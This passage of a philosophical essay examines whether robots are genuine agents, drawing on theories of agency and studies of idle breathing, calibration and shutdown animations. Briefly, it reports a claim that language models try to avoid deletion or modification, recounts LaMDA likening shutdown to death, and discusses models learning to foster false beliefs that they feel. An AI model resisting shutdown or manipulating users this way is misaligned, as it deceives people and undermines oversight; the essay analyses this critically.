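- Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, T, so that R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- Class III systems change their own rule. The output at each step is Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and the next rule depends on the present rule and the present output: Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

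Kagan and colleagues propose that only a Class III system can be an agent, whether it is made of silicon or living neurons. They don't claim that every Class III system is an agent, and their own simulations show why they couldn't. They fed a repeating signal to a simulated memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received in the past. Its output kept tracing the same loop, which indicates memory with a fixed rule. When they added a mechanism that slowly adjusted the component's sensitivity in response to its own activity, the loop began to drift. This was enough for Class III, though the component learned nothing and had no recognisable goal.

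The hierarchy can therefore only rule robots out, and it is doubtful whether it rules out the right ones. The border between Class II and Class III depends on how one describes the system. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes, but the equations governing that change stay the same, so one could equally treat the sensitivity as part of its memory and put the component in Class II. A language model with frozen weights raises the same doubt, since earlier remarks alter how it treats the next one. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks under Class III without saying whether they must still be learning. A wheeled robot with a fixed route planner and a map it keeps up to date would probably fall into Class II, and so not count as an agent, even if it got round every obstacle in the flat.

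Their treatment of the thermostat is also odd, because they put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but give a thermostat of much the same kind as an example of Class II. In the simulation, the switch goes on and off at regular intervals whatever the input, which makes it a timer.

Still, the hierarchy suggests a good question to ask a robot's manufacturer, which is whether anything the robot does changes how it will respond next time. For a fixed animation, the answer is no. Kagan and colleagues also separate agency from feeling. They think moral status requires conscious agency, which a Class III system may well lack.

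### Agents that maintain themselves

All the conditions so far presuppose that there is a robot to satisfy them. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, think this leaves out the most basic part of being an agent. They start from the ordinary idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. They derive three conditions from this idea and hold that a genuine agent must meet all of them.

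Individuality means that a system sets itself apart from its surroundings, without needing an observer to define its boundary. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them in place, and each reaction would gradually stop without the others.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind does most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues' answer is that an agent changes the conditions of the exchange. They write it like this:

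dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. In the third, the agent's own state alters some of those conditions over a period T. For example, someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling through air.

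Normativity means that the system regulates its behaviour by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they don't aim at anything, so they are not actions. A bacterium that swims towards food has something to aim at, because its chemistry will break down without it.

Something must meet all three conditions to count as an agent. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and gets what it needs, but it is not the agent here because the cat does the warming.

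The companion robot does worst on individuality, because its motors, casing and chips would still be there if its owner left it switched off in a cupboard for a year. It does better on asymmetry. When she lifts it onto its dock, it is in the same position as the kitten, but the wheeled robot that drives there itself is changing its own circumstances. Normativity is harder to judge. An engineer chose the 15 per cent battery level at which the head sinks, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which satisfies only norms from outside shouldn't count as a model of agency. Olaf's neck comes closer to having a norm of its own, since too much heat could damage the motor. But the motor is safe when idle, unlike a cell, which falls apart if it stops working.

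Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Like a living thing, a habit can keep itself going, since each repetition makes the next more likely. They suggest that a robot might therefore be an agent if its norms came from the need to maintain an organised set of habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces agency to self-maintaining organisation, beginning with the simplest precursors of cells.

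Habits also help account for the many things people do that don't keep them alive. Smoking, for example, harms the smoker's body but sustains the habit of smoking. However, this answer makes the condition easier to satisfy. If a pattern of behaviour that persists through repetition can supply a norm, then a robot that learned a daily routine and actively restored it after disruptions might have one too.

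This account is about minimal agency. Barandiaran and colleagues leave intentional agency for later work, and nothing in their three conditions mentions experience.

### Fuchs on Sophia

Feeling is the main concern of Fuchs (2022), in *Understanding Sophia?*. Sophia can display about 60 emotional expressions and has joked about the English weather on a London talk show. When it says "That makes me happy", Fuchs holds that there is nobody there to be happy, and that no improvement in the software could change this. The argument goes roughly as follows:

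1. A living thing has to keep its body in a precarious balance by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, and it dies if it fails.
2. In higher animals, feelings such as hunger, displeasure and satisfaction register how well this is going. That is the primary function of consciousness.
3. A robot has no metabolism. People assemble it from finished parts, it recharges its battery from time to time, and it can break down but cannot die.
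4. So a robot has no concern for its own preservation, and it feels nothing.

Fuchs extends the conclusion to agency by adding the premise that intentionality, the way in which a belief or desire is about something, requires consciousness. Given that premise, if Sophia isn't conscious, it has no beliefs or desires either. Someone who rejects the premise could accept all four steps and still think that a robot might have intentional agency.

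Fuchs discusses a four-legged robot that had lost a leg. It used a model of its own body to work out other ways of moving, tested them, and managed to walk on three legs. The robot satisfies the functional conditions about as well as any robot could. Fuchs accepts that it did this but denies that its self-model amounts to self-awareness, because the robot would have to recognise the model as itself, which would require it to already have some sense of self.

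Some of what Fuchs says about machines is out of date. He lists questions that the AI of the time could not answer, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, and language models now answer these easily. But he expected such progress and said it would make no difference, because the argument rests on what the machine is rather than what it can do.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the fourth. Feelings may well help animals stay alive, but this doesn't show that only a metabolism could give rise to them. Metabolism also doesn't seem to be enough for feelings, since bacteria have it and few people think that bacteria feel hungry. Something else must make the difference between a bacterium and a dog, presumably something about the nervous system, and Fuchs would need to show that no machine could have that without being alive. The argument does give us a reason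 to doubt that machines have feelings, since every being that we confidently credit with feelings is alive.

### Self-preservation without metabolism

A less demanding proposal also requires that something be at stake for the robot, but doesn't require biology. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports the view of the researchers Man and Damasio that feelings arise from the need to survive. On this view, as long as people look after a robot's wiring, power and temperature, it doesn't need to worry about itself and so doesn't need feelings.

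*Against Coercion* (2026) applies a similar condition to agency but makes it much easier to meet. A system with long-term goals has to keep track of whether it will still be running, because it can't achieve them if it stops. This gives it a functional counterpart of self-preservation, which the paper holds that language models already have to some degree, since they try to avoid deletion or modification. The paper also requires agents to start actions spontaneously. Most public language models don't, which the paper attributes to how people have designed them. A robot can seem fairly spontaneous with a very simple mechanism, such as Reachy Mini's 15-second timer.

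If any long-term goal brings self-preservation with it, however, then self-preservation adds little to having the goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the relationship well. A delivery robot in a factory has a mission and must maintain certain operating conditions to carry it out. It needs fuel, maintenance, and the trust of the other machines and the supervisors. If a faulty sensor has made it leave packages in the wrong places, it should act to win that trust back. But the robot looks after itself in order to deliver packages, whereas a bacterium finds food in order to stay alive.

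An agent does not have to put its own survival first. A worker bee that stings an intruder usually dies, and a parent who runs into a burning house may die too, yet both are clearly acting. Self-protection is also not enough to make something an agent. A phone that shuts down when it overheats protects itself, but hardly anyone would call it an agent for that.

### Whether goals require life

Functionalists can accept that goals first appeared in living things and still deny that only living things can have them. Although engineers, rather than evolution, shaped the wheeled robot, it is pursuing a goal just as the bacterium is if it has a state that represents a charged battery and tries one route after another until its battery is charged. It doesn't seem to matter that somebody else supplied the goal, since a nurse who follows a doctor's care plan is also acting on a goal that came from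 outside and is no less an agent.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support for this. It treats the survival of organisms and the running of machines that need no human feedback as two forms of autonomy, because both kinds of system can keep going by themselves. But it warns that we learn little from this about either as an agent, and that many philosophers think autonomy requires more than that.

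Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the nurse already had a life in which things mattered to her, and took on the doctor's goal as part of it. If the robot never reaches its dock, it stops, and someone can start it again next week in the same condition. This difference affects what failure means for each of them, and it may well affect whether the robot has any interests we ought to respect. It is less clear why it would affect whether the robot was trying to reach the dock. On that point the functionalist has the better case, because the attempt explains where the robot went and which way it turned at the table, and the robot's lack of a metabolism doesn't help explain either.

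Part of the disagreement comes from the word "genuine". *Generative models of living development* distinguishes three senses of agency in a machine. The first is the ability to coordinate sensing and action around goals. The second adds self-maintenance, norms and an individual history. The third, which the paper calls phenomenal or genuine agency, requires adequate evidence of a first-person perspective. The wheeled robot has the first, lacks most of the second, and gives no good evidence of the third. Two people could agree on all of that and still argue about whether the robot is a genuine agent, if only one of them takes "genuine" to require feeling.

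Suppose someone shuts the kitchen door while the robot's battery is running down. The robot pushes at the door, tries going round through the hall, and goes to look for its owner. A functionalist will say it wants to charge, and Fuchs will say nothing is going badly for it. If agency doesn't require feeling, both could be right.

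## How the appearance changes during waiting, calibration and shutdown

A robot that goes looking for its owner because it can't reach its charger gives her a good reason to see it as an agent. But social robots spend much of the day with nothing to do, and how they look then depends on what their designers chose to fill the time. The same robot may seem alive to its owner when it sways while waiting, mechanical when it calibrates and rather pitiful when she switches it off, even though its software hasn't changed.

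### A breathing loop for a robot with no orders

People are hardly ever still. While they wait, they shift their weight, twist their hair or tap a pen, mostly without noticing. A robot without orders can hold its joints still, but then it looks like a statue.

The software for NAO, the small humanoid, leaves the choice to the programmer. According to *Idle*, a page of its documentation, the robot can do one of three things when no command arrives:

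1. It stays as it is.
2. It goes back to a reference posture and holds it.
3. It plays a breathing animation over and over.

The programmer can turn the breathing on or off separately for different parts of the body, so the arms might breathe while the head keeps still. The standard rate is 12 breaths a minute, and the programmer can set it from 5 to 30. A second setting controls how far the joints move. Big, fast movements could make the animation unstable, so at 30 breaths a minute the software allows only the smallest movements. Any command interrupts the breathing, with a smooth, automatic transition.

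A runner breathes hard because her muscles need oxygen, whereas NAO's breathing motion speeds up when a programmer enters a larger number. One line of code can stop the motion without changing the rest of the robot's software.

Lewis and colleagues, who collected the puppeteers' rules, found little research on breathing as an idle behaviour, and *Evaluating Idle Animation Believability* (2025) describes a similar shortage of work on generating idle motion. People who are asked to idle for a camera may not do it naturally, so the 2025 study recorded people who believed the recording was for something else. It aimed to find out whether animators need genuine idling or whether an acted version will do. A machine can replay a bored person's fidget without being bored itself.

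### Two robots and a memory game

*Keep on Moving!* (Asselborn, Johal and Dillenbourg, 2017) tested idle behaviour on 20 five-year-olds at a school. Each child took turns with two NAO robots in a memory card game on a tablet. Between turns, one robot breathed, changed posture, stretched or scratched itself, while the other did none of this. Each child played three games, each with a different level of idle movement, and rated both robots on a five-point scale after every game.

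The same simple program chose the cards for both robots. It made them forget cards so that a child could win. The chance that a robot had forgotten a card from k rounds ago was, in effect, 1 − 1/k, so it remembered everything from the previous round, half from two rounds back and a quarter from four rounds back. Both robots also used the same gestures for flipping cards, winning and losing.

The children's ratings of the fidgeting robot, compared with the other one, came out like this:

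| Level of idle movement | Time between movements | Friendlier | More human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 seconds | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Medium | 18 seconds | By 0.80 points | No clear difference |
| High | 12 seconds | By 1.38 points | By 1.10 points |

A difference of more than one point on a five-point scale is large for movements as minor as stretching and scratching. But the movements at the higher levels were both bigger and more frequent, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of frequency. The group of 20 children was also small, and Asselborn and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to get a significant result when the difference is in the expected direction.

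The paper calls the second robot "static", which is a little misleading because both robots turned their heads to follow the child's face. The comparison was therefore between a robot that watched the child and one that watched the child and also scratched itself. The shared head-turning may be why the children found the two equally attentive.

The children also rated them equally good at the game, unless one had collected more pairs, when they rated the winner higher. So the children judged skill by results, and the fidgeting affected only how friendly and human the robot seemed. The fidgeting also drew their attention, but they found about the same number of pairs at every level of movement.

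### Idle movement and movement that means something

The fidgeting robot's stretches communicated nothing. *Motions of robots matter!* (2015) compared idle motions like these with meaningful ones while people did a simple task with a robot. People responded more socially when the motions were meaningful. Like Clark and Fischer, the researchers treat this as evidence against the media equation, because an automatic social response shouldn't depend so much on what the robot does. A more mundane explanation is that a meaningful movement in a joint task may contain useful information, which people have a reason to respond to whether or not the robot seems alive.

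Movement can make an object seem alive even if it means nothing and the object has no face or limbs. Mogi, Saito and Nakata (2025), in *MOFU*, described a fluffy ball on hidden wheels that swells from about 21 to 28 centimetres in height and shrinks again. In the version published in 2026, *MOFU* reports what 210 people thought of the robot after watching one of four 20-second videos. They rated how lifelike it was on a scale from 1 to 5:

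| What the robot did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Kept still | 2.12 |
| Turned from side to side | 2.61 |
| Swelled and shrank | 2.96 |
| Did both | 3.17 |

Each kind of movement raised the ratings, but the difference between turning alone and swelling alone was too small to be sure of. The robot took six seconds to swell and shrink, which is close to NAO's standard breathing rate, but it grew by a third each time, which few animals do when they breathe. Two swelling robots seemed no more alive than one. In a further experiment, people found the robot more lifelike when it turned and swelled as it travelled than when it only travelled, but that experiment had 81 participants instead of the 128 the researchers wanted.

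Only the robot that did both scored above the middle of the scale, even though it swelled to a fixed rhythm and responded to nobody. UEC's *Whole-body expansion and contraction make a robot seem more alive*, a summary from the researchers' university, adds that a video leaves out what the robot would feel and sound like in the room.

Touch seems to help a robot appear alive. In *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation* (2026), 30 people held a soft robot with a simulated heartbeat and breathing. Twenty-two called it a companion or a comforting presence, 13 said its movements made it feel alive, and two compared it to a breathing dog. But five people disliked it, some because they found the heartbeat creepy, and two said it would have to respond to them before it seemed alive. An unresponsive rhythm is apparently enough to make a robot seem alive to some people but not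 to others.

The people in these studies spent minutes with a robot, or seconds with a video of one, but living with a robot is different. *Toward Designing User-centered Idle Behaviors for Social Robots in the Home* (Arias, Jeong and colleagues, 2020) draws on a long-term study of Jibo, a small tabletop robot that swivels. Its users complained that it moved constantly and started things unprompted, which they found disruptive and invasive in their homes. Arias and colleagues recommend idle behaviour that leaves owners with a sense of control and privacy.

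Jibo's idle behaviour may have annoyed users because they felt watched, or merely because it was distracting. If they felt watched, the behaviour had succeeded in making Jibo seem like an agent, and that appearance was what bothered them. If they were only distracted, it annoyed them the way a flickering lamp would, without suggesting a mind. The word "invasive" suggests that they felt watched, as they would by a guest who kept looking at them. But people can also find a real camera on a table invasive without imagining that it has a mind.

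### Robots alone and robots in company

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) devised a test of whether a robot seems to have beliefs and desires, which is different from seeming friendly or alive. They called it the InStance test, after Dennett's intentional stance. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid, in an everyday situation. Below them are two sentences, one explaining the robot's behaviour mechanically and the other explaining it by a mental state. In an example from Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, iCub picks one of several tools from a table, and people choose between two explanations, that it grasped the closest object or that it was fascinated by tool use. They move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible, on a scale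 from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

The average among 106 Italian speakers was about 41. This came from a mixture of quite definite answers, as the 89 people who had no experience with robots tended to answer near one end of the slider or the other. The average therefore doesn't mean that people were half inclined to see a mind in everything iCub did, and mostly they weren't. Averages for individual items ranged from 10 for the most mechanical to 78 for the most mental.

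The test's slider presents the two explanations as alternatives, though a person might think both that iCub grasped the closest tool and that it was fascinated, or that neither is true. The test also measures whether people attribute mental states to the robot, not whether they believe it has them. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat a robot as if it had mental states because this is a handy way to explain its behavior.

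Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the items to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that were most statistically consistent with one another. Six show iCub alone and six show it with people. Scores averaged 31 when the robot was alone and 51 when it was with people. The averages were similar in a second sample of 135 people, at 28 and 49.

The original study reported no difference between the two kinds of scene, but it based this on whether answers to the social items varied together, not on whether they were higher. In its published scores, the 21 items listed as having no person in them average about 35, and the other 13 average about 50.

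Spatola and colleagues suggest that an interaction is harder to make sense of than a robot acting alone, and that people simplify it by turning to beliefs and desires. That may be right, but the wording of the sentences could also explain the result. In one item, the mechanical sentence describes iCub as losing its balance for a moment, and the mental one describes it as trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards, which is only possible with an opponent. Scenes with people in them allow for better stories, much as a fight outside the house made Heider and Simmel's disc seem to be hiding. Separating the two explanations would require showing the same movement with the same two sentences, once with a person present and once without.

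The photographs show iCub doing things rather than waiting, so applying this to idle behaviour is a small extrapolation, but it fits what an owner is likely to notice. If the companion robot lifts its head as she enters the kitchen, she can easily explain the movement as a reaction to her, whereas the same movement in an empty kitchen isn't about anything in particular.

### A robot that talked about its calibration

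A robot's sensors become less accurate with use, and the recorded position of a joint can drift from its actual position. To correct this, a robot might turn its head slowly to one end of its range, compare the sensor's reading with the known angle at that point, store the difference, and repeat the process at the other end. Anyone watching sees the head turn slowly towards nothing, stop, and turn back.

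Three experiments from 2022 come close to showing how people react to this. Marchesi and three colleagues gave a total of 119 participants the InStance test before and after they spent time with a real iCub. Each participant watched three two-minute animal videos with the robot. According to Live Science, the sociable version of iCub introduced itself, asked people's names and kept eye contact. It laughed at the funny parts of the videos and acted awestruck at the beautiful ones. The other version made remarks about its calibration and responded to the videos with beeps, which the researchers compared to a car's parking sensor. It couldn't keep eye contact because the researchers had switched off the cameras in its eyes.

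People leaned further towards mental explanations after meeting the sociable robot, but not after meeting the machine-like one. The researchers had expected this, but told Live Science they were very surprised by how well it worked.

The two versions differed in gaze, speech and emotional reactions all at once, so the result doesn't show that calibration makes a robot look mindless. A robot that talked about its calibration might have raised the scores just as much if it had also looked people in the eye and laughed at the otters. The scores might also have stayed the same with a silent robot whose cameras were off, even if calibration was never mentioned.

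A more specific problem is that the test's mechanical sentences sometimes explain iCub's behaviour by calibration. People who had just heard the robot talk about calibrating itself then had to judge whether calibration plausibly explained what it did in a photograph. They had good reason to say yes, at least for those items. Perhaps ten minutes with any moving robot makes people slightly more inclined towards mental explanations, and the talk of calibration cancelled that effect.

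No published experiment seems to have isolated calibration, though it wouldn't be hard to do. A robot could make the same slow turn of the head in front of three groups, with one told that it is calibrating, one that it is looking for something, and one nothing. A second experiment could keep the explanation the same and vary either the movement or whether the robot keeps answering questions. I suspect that failing to respond damages the appearance of inner life more than the movement does, since a head turning slowly from side to side looks much like searching. Lewis and colleagues imagine an observer who takes a calibrating robot's movement for an apathetic shrug, which would be a reasonable mistake.

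The 2022 paper is also easy to overread. All that changed was which of two descriptions people preferred, and someone can agree that iCub "wanted" a tool without supposing that wanting it felt like anything. The title, *Belief in Sharing the Same Phenomenological Experience*, suggests that people thought iCub was enjoying the videos with them, which the test didn't measure. Live Science went further, with a headline claiming that the robot tricked people into thinking it has a mind.

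### Two ways to switch off an arm

Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, studied the moment when a person switches a robot off. They used an industrial arm with seven joints and no face or other human-looking features. Forty students, in two groups of 20, each spent about two minutes sorting screws into a box while the arm leaned over the table and seemed interested. The researcher then asked them to press the power switch so that the arm wouldn't overheat.

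For one group, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, as such arms normally do when they shut down. For the other group, the arm slowly folded in on itself, joint by joint, before the motors lost power. An animator had helped design the folding to look like falling asleep.

Of the 20 who saw the collapse, 17 described it negatively, mostly in words to do with death, such as dying or lifeless, and one called it tragic. Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up slowly were negative, and at least one of those thought it had broken down rather than died. Most of the others said it had gone to sleep or back to its place. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even in a study of this size. Eighteen people in the collapse group also wanted the movement redesigned, and some of them, who hadn't seen the slow fold, suggested something very like it.

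The students also rated the arm on five-point scales after switching it off:

| | After the collapse | After the fold | t, with 38 degrees of freedom | Reported p | Two-sided p from t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 | 1.98 | 0.05 | about 0.055 |
| Animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 | 2.46 | below 0.01 | about 0.019 |
| Intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 | 2.55 | below 0.01 | about 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this big if the ending had no effect. The reported values for animacy and intelligence are too small for an ordinary two-sided test. They fit a one-sided test, which counts differences in one direction only, but the value for likeability fits a two-sided test. With two-sided tests throughout and a standard correction for making three comparisons, the differences in animacy and intelligence remain statistically significant, but the difference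 in likeability does not.

These ratings seem to conflict with the interviews. People who saw the arm "die" rated it as less alive than people who saw it go to sleep, though only a living thing can die. One explanation is that they rated the arm as it was when they filled in the form. A crumpled arm looks less alive than one curled up asleep, even if both have the same motors switched off. Another is that "die" is an ordinary word for what machines do. People say a phone has died when its battery runs out, without meaning that it was ever alive. This everyday use can't explain everything, since one student said that the arm looked helpless as it collapsed, which people don't usually say of a phone. But we should be careful about counting the word "die" as evidence that people saw a living thing.

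Oberlender and Erel go too far when they say that all 40 participants anthropomorphised the arm. One of their examples is a woman who said that it "gently returned to its place", but someone could say something similar of a good kitchen drawer without anthropomorphising it.

The arm did not act on its own before the switch either. The researchers told participants that it was learning to sort and collecting data as it watched, but an operator controlled it by the Wizard of Oz method. The operator ran prepared animations in a set order, with ten seconds between them: a long look at the screws, a show of interest, a short look, and another show of interest. The students therefore saw what looked like an attentive learner, which then appeared to die or fall asleep depending on which ending the researchers had loaded.

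Apart from resembling death and sleep, the collapse and the fold differ in how they move. The collapse is sudden and could look like a fault or even a danger, while the fold is slow, smooth and tidy. Someone may therefore prefer the fold simply because the arm doesn't fall. Testing an arm that lowered itself slowly and stiffly, without seeming to curl up, would help to separate this explanation from the resemblance to sleep. It would also be worth repeating the experiment with people who had already switched the arm off 50 times, because the first collapse is presumably the worst.

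The talk of death is more striking because people can normally reverse a shutdown by pressing the button again. In interviews that Oberlender and Erel review, owners described repairs as treatment and hospital stays. Oberlender and Erel also mention that some companies offer funerals for robots that can't be repaired.

### Robots asleep or switched off in dementia care

A student who says that an arm died knows it is an arm, but some people with dementia may be less sure, and a change of phase can cause them real worry. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants. In one, people suggested that Miro, an animal-like robot that had been switched off, might be sick. In another, a resident saw Pepper in sleep mode and remarked on how saggy he was. Another person screamed and went looking for a robot dog when staff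 took it away to clean it and change its battery.

One person called another robot dog "dead, poor old sod", although it was still moving. According to Wang and colleagues, the person thought it was dead because its movements weren't interactive. Similarly, the two people who commented on the soft robot with the heartbeat wanted it to respond to them. An idle animation can fail to make a robot seem alive, and a robot that moves without responding to anyone may look worse than one that keeps still.

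Many of the people in these studies wavered over whether the robot was alive. Carers in one home said most residents understood that the robot wasn't a real animal, but that this often changed when it moved. One man's view of a robotic cat differed from day today, depending partly on its purring and breathing. Another man, stroking the robot seal Paro, told it that he loved it, then found the battery compartment and observed that it wasn't dead yet.

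Wang and colleagues explain this by two kinds of thinking. Quick, automatic thinking treats breathing and purring as signs of life, and slower thinking usually corrects it. In dementia, the correction may come late or not at all. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the reports come from carers and researchers rather than from people with dementia, and the studies weren't designed to find out which features of a robot produced which beliefs. Some staff also encouraged the illusion, for example by telling a resident that the cat was waiting for her. A resident who then worried when the cat stopped moving was partly responding to what she had been told.

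If some people do mistake a switched-off robot for a sick or dead animal, giving it a sleeping posture would spare them distress. It would also give them another reason to believe that the robot is alive, so a care home has to weigh the comfort against the false belief.

### The same controller behind a different appearance

In several of these cases, researchers changed a robot's appearance without changing how it made decisions. Myrtille and Clementine chose their cards in the same way, regardless of which one was scratching itself. The arm that folded and the arm that collapsed had already gone through the same routine with the screws. A NAO that makes breathing movements can run the same program as one that doesn't. If genuine agency depends on what a robot pursues and how it adjusts, the robot that seemed friendlier and the arm that seemed sleepier had no more of it than the others.

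Adding an animation does change the control system, since an animation is software too, but it made no difference to which card the robot turned over. The breathing loop also gives Dennett no reason to credit the robot with a further belief or desire, because the next breath can be predicted with a clock. The conclusion would be different if the designers tied the animation to something that guided the robot's choices. Olaf's neck, by contrast, sinks as its motor heats up, and this change in posture is part of how the robot protects itself.

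It's just as easy to go wrong in the other direction. A robot that has stopped moving may be busy. The companion robot could be doing any of these things:

| What the robot is doing | What its owner sees | What may be running |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Breathing, swaying and blinking | A looped animation and not much else |
| Calibrating | Dark eyes, a slow turn of the head and no response | A program that measures errors in the joints and corrects them |
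| Sleeping | A slumped, still body | A microphone and a program that listens for the robot's name |
| Working out a route | A still body with its eyes open | A search through its map of the flat |
| Switched off | A slumped, still body | Nothing |

The owner can't tell the third row from the fifth by looking. She may also rank the first two the wrong way round, because she is likely to find the robot most alive when it breathes and least alive when it calibrates. During calibration the robot acts, measures the result and adjusts, while the breathing loop doesn't adjust to anything. Calibration is therefore the better candidate for minimal agency, though it may still fall short because it follows a fixed routine and acts on the robot's own body rather than its surroundings.

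An interruption doesn't show that a robot was never an agent. People lose consciousness every night and still want the same job in the morning. While a robot is off, however, it isn't pursuing anything. Its map and charging goal may still be in memory, but it won't move towards the dock however low the battery gets, so predictions based on its goals will fail until someone switches it on again. By contrast, a sleeping person's brain keeps working and will wake her if the smoke alarm sounds. A robot in sleep mode is more like her than one that is off, because it can still detect its name.

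None of these changes is much evidence about whether a robot feels anything. A person in a dreamless sleep feels nothing, but we don't conclude that she feels nothing when awake. Similarly, a robot that goes blank for calibration might or might not feel something the rest of the time. The slow fold is no better evidence than the blankness. If the arm had been capable of suffering, an animation that made its shutdown look peaceful wouldn't have shown that it was peaceful. If the arm had no feelings, only the students felt anything tragic in its collapse.

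Designers can also make a robot's signs of life independent enough to continue when its other functions fail. Reachy Mini's breathing doesn't depend on its language model, so if the connection to the model failed, the robot could presumably keep breathing, and people might not notice the failure until someone spoke to it and got no answer.

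## Whether a better appearance is evidence of genuine agency

A robot's lively appearance can't prove that it is an agent, because stored clips, hidden operators and, in principle, Block's lookup machine could all produce the same appearance. But it can raise the probability that the robot is an agent, just as a cough makes pneumonia a little more likely without proving it. How far it raises the probability depends on how often robots that aren't agents look the same. An owner whose robot goes on breathing after losing the connection that lets it talk would therefore be overreacting to ignore appearances altogether.

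### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her new companion robot has intentional agency, and it then greets her warmly at the door. (The figures in this example are invented.) To work out how the greeting should affect her estimate, she can imagine 10,000 robots, of which 100 are agents and 9,900 are not.

If 90 per cent of the 100 agents and 30 per cent of the 9,900 others greet people like this, then 90 agents and 2,970 non-agents do so. The greeting therefore raises the probability that a robot is an agent from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent (90 out of 3,060), which is still low.

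Now suppose designers notice how much people like the greeting, and build it into other robots until 90 per cent of the non-agents give it too. There are now 90 agents among 9,000 greeters, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. The greeting may be warmer and better timed than before, but she can no longer learn anything about agency from it.

A harder test, which 60 per cent of agents and 2 per cent of non-agents pass, would be far more useful. Among 100 agents and 9,900 non-agents, 60 agents and 198 non-agents would pass, so a robot that passed would have about a 23 per cent chance of being an agent. Although many agents would fail, passing would be good evidence of agency because so few non-agents would pass.

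The general rule is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of agents that do it ÷ share of non-agents that do it)

The odds here start at 1 to 99. The original greeting multiplies them by 3, the widely copied greeting by 1 and the harder test by 30. The starting point matters too, as the last two columns show:

| What the robot does | Agents that do it | Non-agents that do it | Probability, starting from 1% | Probability, starting from 20% |
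|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greets her, before designers copy the greeting | 90% | 30% | 3% | 43% |
| Greets her, after they copy it | 90% | 90% | 1% | 20% |
| Passes the harder test | 60% | 2% | 23% | 88% |
| Fails the harder test | 40% | 98% | 0.4% | 9% |

Two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether the robot is an agent, if one of them thought robot agents were more common to begin with.

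An owner can also easily count the same evidence several times. If a greeting, a sway and a sad look each independently tripled the odds that a robot is an agent, together they would raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent. But they usually come from one design team that set out to make the robot charming. Once the owner has seen the greeting, she should expect the sway and the sad look whether or not the robot is an agent, so they add very little evidence.

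On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that can be predicted by attributing beliefs, so a long and varied enough record of such behaviour is more than evidence of belief. A single greeting isn't such a record, so he could accept these calculations. To judge whether the robot feels anything, the owner would need a separate starting estimate and separate rates.

### The gaming problem

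In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked his conversations with the company's language model LaMDA because he had come to believe it could feel. One of its replies was that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security rules. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch open an essay in Aeon magazine with this case. York University's news site, YFile (2023), reproduced the essay.

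When a person talks about a fear of dying, that is good evidence of fear. LaMDA's developers had trained it on a vast amount of human writing to produce what a person might say, so it would probably have talked about such a fear whether or not it felt anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. In their sense, gaming happens when a system without feelings draws on human data to mimic behaviour that tends to persuade people it has feelings, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

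More insistent pleading would not be better evidence of an inner life. Andrews and Birch imagine asking a language model for a soldering iron advertisement and being told that it is too anxious and miserable to write one and only wants to convince the user that it is sentient. They would still suspect gaming, partly because their own article would end up in some model's training data. Such behaviour could also serve an objective the system was trained on. For example, if developers train it to maximise user satisfaction, and users are more satisfied when they believe that their companion has feelings, it may learn to encourage that belief.

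Robots' facial expressions and gestures have the same problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face looks pained when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only has to register the pressure and map it to an expression modelled on a typical human response, so its wince isn't evidence of pain, even though the researchers weren't trying to convince anyone that it hurts.

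Scientists do rely on behaviour when they look for pain in animals. Andrews and Birch describe three markers:

- Wound tending: the animal nurses and protects an injury until it heals.
- Motivational trade-off: it gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only if the stimulus is severe enough.
- Conditioned place preference: it comes to avoid a place where it was hurt, and to favour a place where it got pain relief.

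Evidence of this type helped to change opinions about octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which UK law now recognises as sentient. An octopus hasn't learned from human data how to look hurt. Birch likewise says in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that nobody has to worry that a mouse knows what humans find persuasive.

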